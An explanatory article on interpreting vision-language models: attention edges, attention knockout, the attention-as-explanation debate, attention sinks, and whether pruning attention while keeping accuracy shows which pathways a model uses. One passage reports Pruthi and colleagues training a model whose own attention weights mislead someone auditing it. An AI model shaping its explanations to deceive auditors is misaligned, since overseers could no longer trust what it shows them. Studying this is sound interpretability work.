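# Does pruning attention edges while keeping task accuracy reveal the pathways a vision-language model uses?

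## Attention edges in a vision-language model and the claim made about them

A vision-language model takes an image or a video and some text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Attention, a mechanism inside that network, carries information from one part of the input to another, including from the picture to the words of the question. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which of the millions of attention connections matter for an answer.

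One way to find out which pathways a vision-language model uses is to disable some of its connections. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) did this to models that answer questions about videos. They kept the connections that earlier tests had marked as important and disabled the rest, which made up 58% of the total in one model. Scores on standard question sets barely changed, and they took this as support for their account of how the models work. Concluding that a model uses the remaining connections because it still answers well with them alone is an inference. Judging it requires knowing fairly precisely what a connection is and what disabling one does.

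### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. An image has no words to look up, so most vision-language models cut it into small square patches, and a separate network, the vision encoder, computes a vector for each patch. A small projection network then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses, and the converted vectors are called visual tokens.

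The number of visual tokens per image varies by model. The original DeepStack model turns a square view 336 pixels wide into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 visual tokens, according to Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. The newer Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one token, according to the Qwen Team (2025) in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Google's Gemma 4 family caps each image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens. One Gemma 4 model replaces the vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication on raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels, according to the Gemma Team (2026) in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. For video, a model samples frames and treats each as an image. Kim and colleagues used eight frames of 144 tokens, or 1,152 visual tokens per clip.

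The model then joins the visual and text tokens into one sequence. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the common arrangement, in which all the visual tokens come before the text tokens. From there on, the language model applies the same arithmetic to both. Each place in the sequence is called a position, and the answer begins at the last one.

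Some newer models depart from this scheme in a way that matters for tracing information. Qwen3-VL takes extra features from intermediate stages of its vision encoder and adds them to the vectors at the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, so some image information enters after the language model's input.

### The residual stream

The language model consists of a stack of layers, 32 of them in the main model that Kim and colleagues studied. Every position has a running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang and colleagues write the update for position *i* at layer *ℓ* as

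h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention module and *f* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: the stream itself does no processing, and layers pass results to one another by writing to it and reading from it. What a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it.

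The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is the only module that moves information between positions, so researchers who want to trace how a picture's content reaches the answer concentrate on it. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix, which gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The one with the highest score is the prediction.

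### The attention formula and its mask

Each attention module contains several heads, units that work side by side. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much the first position takes from the second. The value is the content that it takes. For all positions at once, the head computes

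softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values with one row per position. The product QKᵀ is a square table of scores, where the entry in row *i*, column *j* measures how well query *i* matches key *j*. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this form of attention in *Attention Is All You Need*. They divided the scores by √d, where *d* is the length of a query or key vector, because they suspected that long vectors give large scores and that large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small for effective training. The softmax raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the row's total, which gives weights that add up to one across the row. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values at the positions it reads from. The head passes this average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

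M is the mask, a table of the same shape as the scores, with a 0 where position *i* may read from position *j* and minus infinity where it may not. For example, suppose the last position has scores of 2 for an image token, 1 for a word in the question and 0 for itself. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask entry for the image token is changed to minus infinity, its weight becomes exactly zero, because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero. The other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27 because the row must add up to one.

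Generative language models normally have a mask of this sort, called the causal mask. It prevents each position from reading from later ones, so the model cannot use text it has not yet produced. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens therefore cannot read from the question, though the question tokens can read from the image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3 lets patches within an image read from each other in both directions, but they still cannot read from a question that follows.

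Attention knockout adds minus infinities to the mask while the model is running and leaves its learned weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues took the technique from work by Mor Geva and colleagues on text-only models, and *From Vision to Language* (2026) adopted it as an established method. If the mask blocks the pair (*i*, *j*) in one layer, the attention output at position *i* no longer depends on the input at position *j*, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states formally. This guarantee covers only that layer's attention. Knockout is also milder than deleting a token. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that when researchers block text tokens from attending to a patch, other patches can still attend to it.

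(Notation is a trap here. Some formulas put the reading position first and others put the position it reads from first. Zhang and colleagues use the first order in their formula for the causal mask and the second in their formula for knockout. It is safer to go by the words.)

### Two different things called an edge

An attention edge is the permission for one token position to read from another in a given layer, represented by one entry of the mask. Kim and colleagues use a single mask for each layer, so cutting an edge cuts it for every head in that layer. They count one edge for each permitted pair of positions in each layer. With 1,152 video tokens and 100 text tokens, the first position may read only from itself, the second from two positions, and so on up to 1,252, which gives 784,378 edges per layer and about 25 million over 32 layers. Roughly 85% of them join one video token to another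 because most of the tokens are video tokens.

In this line of work, a pathway is a set of attention edges. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines three such sets: from image positions to the last position, from image positions to the text, and from the text to the last position. Visual information can reach the answer in one hop through the first set. It can also take two hops through the question's words, but the second hop must happen in a later layer than the first.

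Researchers who study circuits, meaning small parts of a network that account for one behaviour, use the word "edge" for something else. Their networks have components (heads and MLPs) as nodes, and a component edge is the connection through which one component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, start from the fact that the input to any component is a sum:

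y(i) = f(i) applied to [ y(0) + y(1) + … + y(i−1) ]

Here y(0) is the initial embedding of the input and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Each term in the sum is one edge. A head has separate incoming edges for its query, its key and its value, since these can draw on different earlier results. CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, has 3.88 million component edges, regardless of input length.

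Bhaskar and colleagues also cut edges differently, without changing the mask. They run the model on a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in the respect under study, and record each component's output. To remove an edge, they replace only that edge's term in the sum with the recorded value and let the rest of the calculation proceed.

Suppose a model is given a picture of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?" Cutting the attention edge from a patch of the bus to the word "colour" in layer 12 stops every head in that layer from moving information from that patch to that word. The same heads work as usual everywhere else. Cutting the component edge from head 7 of layer 12 to the MLP of layer 15 removes that head's output from the MLP's input at all positions, but does not block attention between any positions.

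Elhage and colleagues observe that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result. A map of attention edges can include the link from the bus to "colour" without showing which head is responsible, or whether it carries hue, shape or location. Likewise, a component circuit can include head 7 without showing which patches it read from. Applying a finding about one kind of edge to the other therefore takes an extra argument. A component circuit that passes strict tests doesn't directly support a map of attention edges, and a flaw in one method of cutting edges need not affect the other.

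### The inference, premise by premise

Kim and colleagues write that the attention edges they kept "suffice for accurate answer generation", which is a claim about what the model can do with only those edges. They also write that their findings "validate our characterization of the effective information flow pathways", which is a claim about what the intact model does. They do not explain how the second claim follows from the first. The argument seems to need four premises.

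1. **Cutting an edge removes the information route it names.** If the content of the image has already reached the question's words in an earlier layer, then blocking the words from the image in a later layer removes less than the description of the cut implies.
2. **Preserved accuracy shows that the pruned model behaves as the full model does.** Accuracy is a count of right answers. Two models can each get 70 questions out of 100 right and still disagree about many of them.
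3. **A pruned model that behaves the same computes the same way.** Pruning, which here means running the model on the retained edges alone, changes the numbers that later layers receive. If a city closes half its streets and everyone still gets to work, the open streets are clearly enough for the traffic, but some people may have driven a different way the day before.
4. **No other subgraph would have passed.** A subgraph is simply a selection of edges. If a quite different selection would have kept accuracy just as high, the test gives no reason to name this one as the model's own.

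Conclusion: the retained edges are the pathways the model uses.

If any one of these is missing, the pruned model could keep its score even though the full model ordinarily relies on edges outside the retained set. Circuit researchers describe part of this with the terms sufficiency (the retained part can do the task alone), necessity (the model fails without it) and completeness (it includes everything that contributes).

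The inference also differs from the one usually drawn from attention knockout. Zhang and colleagues infer that important information probably travels along an edge if blocking it makes performance much worse. The pruning inference starts instead from preserved accuracy, which has more possible explanations. The model may not have been using the blocked edges, or it may have had a substitute for them. Salazar and colleagues therefore object that attention ablations can establish whether a model is able to answer without some part, but not whether it normally uses that part.

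### What depends on the answer

Engineers want maps of this kind so they can diagnose errors and edit models. When a model hallucinates a dog in a picture, whoever has to fix it would like to know whether the error arose among the image tokens, as information passed from them to the question's words, or at the last position. Kim and colleagues trace wrong answers through their video models in this way. *VLA-Trace* (2026) extends attention knockout to models that control robots, where the blocked edges run from the positions that produce movements to the image or the instruction. Zhang and colleagues present their map as groundwork for locating multimodal information in a model and editing it. An edit to a route that the model does not ordinarily use may have no effect or an unintended one.

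Kim and colleagues suggest that interactions outside the retained layer ranges add little to the final decision, so a system could skip some of that computation to run faster. Faster inference only requires that the reduced model keep answering well on the inputs it will receive in deployment, whichever edges the full model was using. Diagnosis and editing require the stronger conclusion that the retained edges are the ones the full model uses, because the full model is what an engineer wants to explain or repair.

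## Attention weights as evidence of what a model uses

Before researchers began pruning attention edges, many simply inspected the attention weights. A model computes these weights whenever it runs, so collecting them takes almost no extra work. Each position's weights also add up to one, so each weight can be read as a share of that position's attention. Researchers can overlay the weights from one word to the image tokens on the picture, making a heat map whose bright patches seem to show which parts of the image the model used. In a good case, the heat map for the word "bird" is brightest over the bird.

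There is a decent reason to find attention maps persuasive, because the weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer, whereas many other explanations come from a separate method applied afterwards. The maps also tend to look sensible, and the survey *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that they closely resemble human judgments of where to attend. But a map can match a person's judgment even when the model's answer didn't depend on the patches it highlights.

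### The debate over text models

Researchers first argued this out over text models of an older design. A recurrent network called an LSTM read a text word by word in both directions and produced a vector h(t), the hidden state, for each word *t*. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight α(t) and averaged the hidden states:

h(α) = α(1)h(1) + α(2)h(2) + … + α(T)h(T)

The model made its prediction from this average using a simple output layer, and it had only one set of attention weights per text. Those weights should therefore be easier to interpret as importance than the weights in a vision-language model with dozens of layers.

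Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is altered slightly, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much it changes when the word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each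 other better than either did with attention weights.

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling a text's weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had originally had a large weight. They also used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", while the altered weights highlighted "was". The model's output was 0.01, a strongly negative prediction, with both sets of weights. Jain and Wallace reasoned that "waste" and "was" could not both be the word responsible, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

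There were exceptions. When the model predicted diabetes from a hospital record, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in such records are enough to show whether the patient has diabetes.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Arithmetically, a minus infinity in the mask does the same to one row of a single attention layer. For comparison, they repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight. They called the results for single weights "tentatively positive", but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. They also removed many weights at once, starting from the highest. According to Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Serrano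 and Smith often had to remove so many weights to change the decision that attention could not identify the responsible words.

### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this training by inserting weights from outside, separately for each text. This gives the search for alternative weights a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the weights only have to combine them into the same single score. They argued that a fair alternative is a complete trained model that produces different weights consistently over a whole dataset and still makes the same predictions.

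So they tried to train one. For each text, the training procedure minimised

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where *a* is the new model and *b* the original. TVD (total variation distance) measures the gap between their predictions, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the gap between their weights, and λ sets how much the second counts against the first. On IMDb, the new model had an F1 score of 0.906 against 0.902 for the original. (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) The average divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.405, on a measure that cannot exceed 0.693. Adversaries of the fair kind therefore exist, though their weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

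Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On one news dataset, a model with all attention weights fixed to be equal had an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. Showing that altered weights leave predictions unchanged on such a task is weak evidence about attention in general, so they dropped the two news datasets. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases already varied a good deal between runs, so large divergences there are weaker evidence than they seem.

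In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights record which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's reported F1 scores on four tasks. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
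| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly better than the adversary's on three of the four tasks, which is good evidence that the learned weights are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words, because the test replaces the LSTM.

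### What each side conceded

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not the ground truth about importance, that their altered weights might be unlikely under the model's attention component, and that a prediction may have several reasonable explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing. They also confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide one true explanation. In their view, much depends on whether a researcher wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

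Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that, with both ways of finding adversaries, researchers cannot tell whether a very different set of weights is a deception or another good explanation unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the trained-adversary method did not yield different weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the freedom to change the weights in the earlier results may therefore be due to the simplicity of the classification tasks.

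The most worrying case is probably from Pruthi and colleagues, who changed the training procedure so that a model's own attention weights could mislead someone auditing it. People found the resulting maps believable. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights detached from the model does not apply here, because the model uses these weights to compute its answer.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong. They isolate a part of the attention matrix, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predictions on language tasks that require context. But even this defence depends on separating efficient attention from the raw weights, and heat maps normally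 show the raw weights.

It seems settled that learned attention weights often carry information about which inputs matter for a task, but that a large weight does not by itself establish that the prediction depended on that input.

### Why a large weight can mislead

The mechanics of attention explain a good part of this. A weight only says how much of a value vector to take, and value vectors differ in size. Take the earlier picture of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?" Suppose that in one head the last position reads from just two image tokens, a patch of road with weight 0.8 and a patch of the bus with weight 0.2. Suppose also that, after the head's output matrix, the road's value vector is (0.1, 0) and the bus's is (0, 3). The contributions to the residual stream are then

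- road: 0.8 × (0.1, 0) = (0.08, 0)
- bus: 0.2 × (0, 3) = (0, 0.6)

A heat map would show the road as four times as bright as the bus, but the bus contributes 7.5 times as much. A token that adds almost nothing itself can still affect how much the others add. If a mask blocks the road patch, the bus's weight rises to 1 and its contribution becomes (0, 3), five times what it was.

The other difficulty is that a token's vector changes as it passes through the layers. Let the vectors start as (1, 0) for the road and (0, 1) for the bus, so that the first number stands for road content and the second for bus content. In an early layer, the road patch reads from the bus patch and adds a copy of what it finds, which makes its vector (1, 1). In a later layer, the last position gives weight 0.9 to the road patch and 0.1 to the bus patch. If the head passes values on unchanged, it reads

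0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 1.0)

More than half of the information that arrives is about the bus, and nine tenths of that came through the road patch. So an attention heat map over the original picture would suggest that the model was using the road.

Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in their LSTMs, where a word's hidden state can contain information from every other word. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. If anything, vision-language models mix information more than LSTMs do. Most vision encoders let every patch attend to every other, so an image token may hold content from elsewhere in the picture before it reaches the language model.

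### Visual attention sinks

Tokens with a large weight and a small contribution are common in vision-language models. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that some image tokens receive large weights from every word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, the words "knife" and "cup" each put weight on the object they name, but also on the same few unrelated patches.

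Kang and colleagues traced the pattern to massive activations, which are a few entries in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest. In this model they are entries 1415 and 2533. The same two entries are oversized in the token that marks the start of every text. Language models are known to put large attention weights on that token although it carries very little meaning, because a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Kang and colleagues classed an image token as a visual attention sink if either entry was at least 20 times the vector's root mean square. These sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last one. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens.

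To test whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the text tokens from attending to them, then asked the model whether an object was in a picture. Performance hardly changed, but it fell markedly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens instead. They also measured contributions directly, using the length of the weighted value vector after the output matrix, and found that the sinks contributed much less than image tokens did on average. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy, and the result matches the road patch in the first example.

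The knockout comparison has weaknesses that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. They also drew new random tokens in every layer, while sinks are much the same from layer to layer, so the two conditions differ in more than the kind of token blocked.

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues took 60% of the weight on sinks, including text sinks such as the opening marker, and gave it to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already focused on informative parts of the image raised accuracy on the object questions from 84.8% to 85.9%, but doing it in all heads left the model unable to produce usable answers, and it scored zero on three benchmarks. They think the redistribution damaged heads whose work has little to do with the image. The experiment didn't separate visual sinks from text sinks, but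 it shows that weight on an uninformative token can matter to how a head functions and so isn't always surplus.

### Heads and tokens that carry the image

Sinks are one kind of misleading weight. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared weights with causal effects more broadly in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and studied 200 photographs for which the model had answered correctly.

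Disabling one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score in 80% of cases, perhaps because other heads made up for the missing one. So they disabled many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear formula:

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xₖ is 1 if head *k* is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and θₖ estimates that head's contribution. To disable a head, they replaced what it reads from the image with an average, which should disturb the model less than zeros would. For every model, the formula explained on average more than 77% of the variation in the score.

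One study found no significant correlation between an attention head's contribution and the weight it puts on the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers put a lot of weight on image tokens but contributed little. A researcher who picked heads by their image attention would therefore pick many that contribute little.

Weights matched contribution more closely for individual image tokens. Kim, Kang and colleagues applied the same method to tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.70 between weight and contribution, so a linear relation accounts for about half of the variation. Many tokens with large weights had little effect on the answer. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, although only some of the object's tokens mattered. A few background tokens also mattered, possibly because the vision encoder stores information about the whole picture in them.

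Even so, they concluded that keeping the tokens with large weights could be enough to maintain the flow of information from image to text. Both findings can hold because a large selection can include everything the model needs along with much that it doesn't. The same could be true of the attention edges kept after pruning. But the study covers one very simple task, and weights may track importance better or worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

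### Which attention, and in which layer

Engineers discard image tokens to make models faster, and they often use attention weights to choose which ones. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of these weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A common source is the class token, an extra token in the vision encoder that gathers information about the whole image. Its weights ought to favour the salient objects.

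Takezoe and colleagues tested this by using a segmentation tool to mark the foreground of each image. Choosing tokens by the class token's weights worked better when they chose only from the foreground, especially when they kept few tokens. Random foreground tokens did about as well as the tokens the class token ranked highest in the whole image. The class token's weights therefore miss much of what is salient, which they connect with vision encoders' tendency to put large weights on uniform background.

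Weights inside the language model were more useful, provided they came from text tokens. Image tokens give more weight to tokens late in the sequence, which usually represent the lower part of the picture, regardless of what it contains. Text tokens do this much less. Takezoe and colleagues took weights from one layer at a time and used them to discard 90% of the image tokens at the second layer. Weights from the text tokens, or from the last token of the instruction, worked better than those from image tokens at almost every depth. With weights from layer 8 or a little later, the model kept over 95% of its original performance. Weights from the shallowest and deepest layers were less reliable because most of the attention there went to uninformative regions.

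This gives a practical reason to trust heat maps of text-to-image attention in the middle layers over others. But the test measures the model's performance after the tokens are selected, so it can only show that the chosen tokens are sufficient.

An attention weight alone cannot establish whether an answer depended on the information one position received from another, because that requires knowing what the model would have answered without that information. A weight is best treated as a hypothesis about what the model uses. Researchers turned to cutting attention edges to test such hypotheses.

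## What blocking an attention edge removes

Most researchers who cut attention edges in vision-language models use attention knockout, including those who ran the video-model pruning experiment. Premise 1 assumes that a knockout removes the information route it targets. A knockout stops one position from attending to another in a given layer, but the information may still get through, because a model with dozens of layers can move the same content in many ways.

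### The procedure

Mor Geva, Jasmijn Bastings, Katja Filippova and Amir Globerson proposed attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). To study how a text-only model retrieves a fact, they blocked the last position from attending to certain words and measured how much the prediction worsened. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one could test whether the last position needs to attend directly to "Eiffel Tower", and in which layers. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to images in 2024 and also tested attention from the question's words to the image.

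The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the source positions, such as all the image tokens, and the target positions that should no longer read from them, such as all the words of the question.
2. Choose the layers. Researchers often block a band of neighbouring layers, called a window, and repeat the test with the window centred on each layer in turn.
3. In those layers, set the mask entry for every pair of target and source to minus infinity, in every head.
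4. Run the model with and without the block, and compare the probability it gives to its original answer.

If that probability is p₁ without the block and p₂ with it, the result is

relative change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

If the probability of the model's original answer falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is −60%. A fall from 0.90 to 0.63 is a change of −30%, but the model still gives the same answer because no other answer can have a probability above 0.37. This measure can therefore detect damage that doesn't change accuracy.

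### What the first image studies found

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model with 40 layers. They used six kinds of question about real photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", averaging about 920 examples per kind. They analysed only questions the model had answered correctly, and blocked attention edges in nine layers at a time.

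Blocking attention from the last position to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on one kind of question. Blocking attention from the last position to the question cut the answer's probability by up to about 30% on questions about an object's attributes, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the question's words to the image had the largest effect, cutting the probability by about 60% on average with the window in layers 0 to 4. With the window around layer 10, the probability fell by about 21% on four of the six kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information first moves into the question's words and reaches the last position from there.

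They then separated the image patches showing objects mentioned in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches for most of the drop around layer 10. They take this to mean that general information about the image reaches the question's words first, and details about the relevant objects reach them later. However, the two groups of patches may differ in size, so the comparison partly reflects how many patches were blocked.

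Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer answers. They gave InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, 80 photographs and the request "describe the image". They compared its normal description of each photograph with the one it wrote under a knockout. GPT-4 listed the objects in both descriptions and matched them, which gave an F1 score for the overlap. Human raters agreed with GPT-4's judgments about 96% of the time. The practical maximum score is about 0.8, the level reached when a knockout did almost no harm, because GPT-4 didn't always identify objects consistently.

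When attention from the generated words to the image was blocked in every layer, the F1 score was still 0.4. For a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the model described a black cat sitting in a white sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. For a photograph of a marine in a white cap, it described a person in sunglasses and a black cap. The correct details must have come through the words of the request, which could still attend to the image.

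Kaduri and colleagues also had the model process an image with a request to describe it, discarded the image tokens, and asked yes-or-no questions that the model had to answer using only what the request's tokens had stored. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The model scored 73.5% on the type of scene and 72.5% on artworks, but 56.7% on whether an object was present and 46.7% on both counting and colour. With the whole image available, it scored above 80% on all of these. The request's tokens had therefore stored the gist of the image but few details. The tokens of a question about a particular object may store more about that object, as the drop that Zhang and colleagues found around layer 10 suggests.

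The opposite cut, which stopped the request's words from attending to the image but let the generated words attend to it in every layer, gave an F1 score of zero. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request's words hold a compressed version of the image that the model needs. But the outputs they show are refusals, in which the model denied having access to visual content or repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry". Perhaps the cut removed the signal that there was an image to describe, so the model never began to retrieve information from it. If so, the result shows that the request's words must attend to the image before a description can start, but not how much of the description's content passes through them.

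### What happens to the other inputs

Blocking an attention edge also changes the edges left in place, because the remaining weights must still add up to one. If a position attends to three tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, which is 2.5 times their original values. In general, blocking tokens that hold a share *w* of the weight multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − *w*).

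An alternative is to let the softmax run normally and then set the blocked weights to zero. The others stay at 0.3 and 0.1, but the row now adds up to 0.4, and the head never produces such a row by itself. Let *b* be the average value of the blocked tokens and *r* the average value of the rest, each weighted by attention. The head's output is then

- with no cut: *w b* + (1 − *w*) *r*
- with the edges masked before the softmax: *r*
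- with the weights zeroed after the softmax: (1 − *w*) *r*

Let the three tokens have values of 5, 2 and 4. The intact head outputs 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.0. Masking the first token gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, and zeroing its weight gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Zeroing lowers the output by 3.0, which is exactly what the token contributed. Masking lowers it by only 1.5, because the remaining tokens' weights increase to sum to 1.

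Masking therefore changes the output less in this example, but it can also hide a contribution. The change it causes is *w*(*r* − *b*), which is zero whenever the blocked tokens carry the same content as the average of the rest. If the first token's value had been 2.5, blocking it would not have changed the head's output, even though the token would have supplied more than half of it. Image tokens are often redundant in this way because neighbouring patches, such as those of a blue wall, can look alike.

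The amplification can also produce an effect that looks like a finding. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) applied knockout to models that process sound as well as video. In one task, the model had to match a sound or an image to one of four candidates and answer with a letter. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the letters of the wrong options, the probability of the right answer rose. They infer that the wrong options compete with the right one. They may well be correct, but the mask would also have shifted weight from the wrong letters to everything else, including the right letter. Zeroing the weights after the softmax would help separate the two explanations, because it removes the wrong letters without increasing the weight on the right one.

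An attention sink among the blocked tokens makes the imbalance worse, because blocking it removes little content but frees a lot of weight.

### Relays

The more serious problem for premise 1 is that information can take another route. Suppose a prompt contains a picture of a street, then "What colour is the bus?", then "Answer in one word." In an early layer, the full stop at the end may attend to "colour" and "bus" and store some of their information. If a knockout then blocks attention from the last position to the question in every layer, the last position can still get that information by attending to the full stop. A token that passes content on in this way is called a relay, and the content arrives in two hops. A knockout that covers only some layers leaves more routes open. The last position may have attended to the question before the blocked layers, so that the content is already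 in its residual stream, or it may attend to the question after them.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) discuss this in an appendix to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* about their own knockout. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 250 pairs of an image and a yes-or-no question, placing the question either before or after the image. In all 36 layers, they blocked the last position from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size. The table shows how accuracy changed from its values without a cut, which were 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the image first.

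| Blocked from the last position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.004 | −0.008 |

With the question after the image, blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the drop is small because every other position can still attend to the question. The tokens between the question and the answer copy its content, and the last position attends to those tokens. The researchers therefore describe the drop as the contribution of direct attention alone, beyond what the intermediate tokens supply.

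Relays must be part of the reason the drop is small, but the main reason may be that the model had little accuracy to lose on these questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the right answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The intact model was then only 0.088 above guessing, and the drop of 0.056 is nearly two thirds of that margin.

When the image came first, blocking attention from the last position to the image had no effect (the 0.000 in the table), but the model could still have used the image. In this order, the question's words can attend to the image and pass its content on, which is the route that Zhang and colleagues had found in other models. When the question came first, its words could not attend to the image, and the direct route from the image to the last position mattered.

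### What stays in the model after a cut

The knockout in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) removes attention from the chosen positions to the image tokens in every head. It leaves intact the image tokens, all other attention edges, and everything the model computed before the block began. If the question tokens attended to the image before then, they retain the information they took from it. The researchers could block the question and the reply separately, so they could measure how much this stored information mattered.

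Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, and one task was to count the objects of a given colour in a simple computer-generated scene. When the model answered at once, blocking the reply's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy at any depth. Blocking its attention to the question's words reduced accuracy if the block began before about layer 44. The model had apparently taken in all the necessary information from the image before it started to reply.

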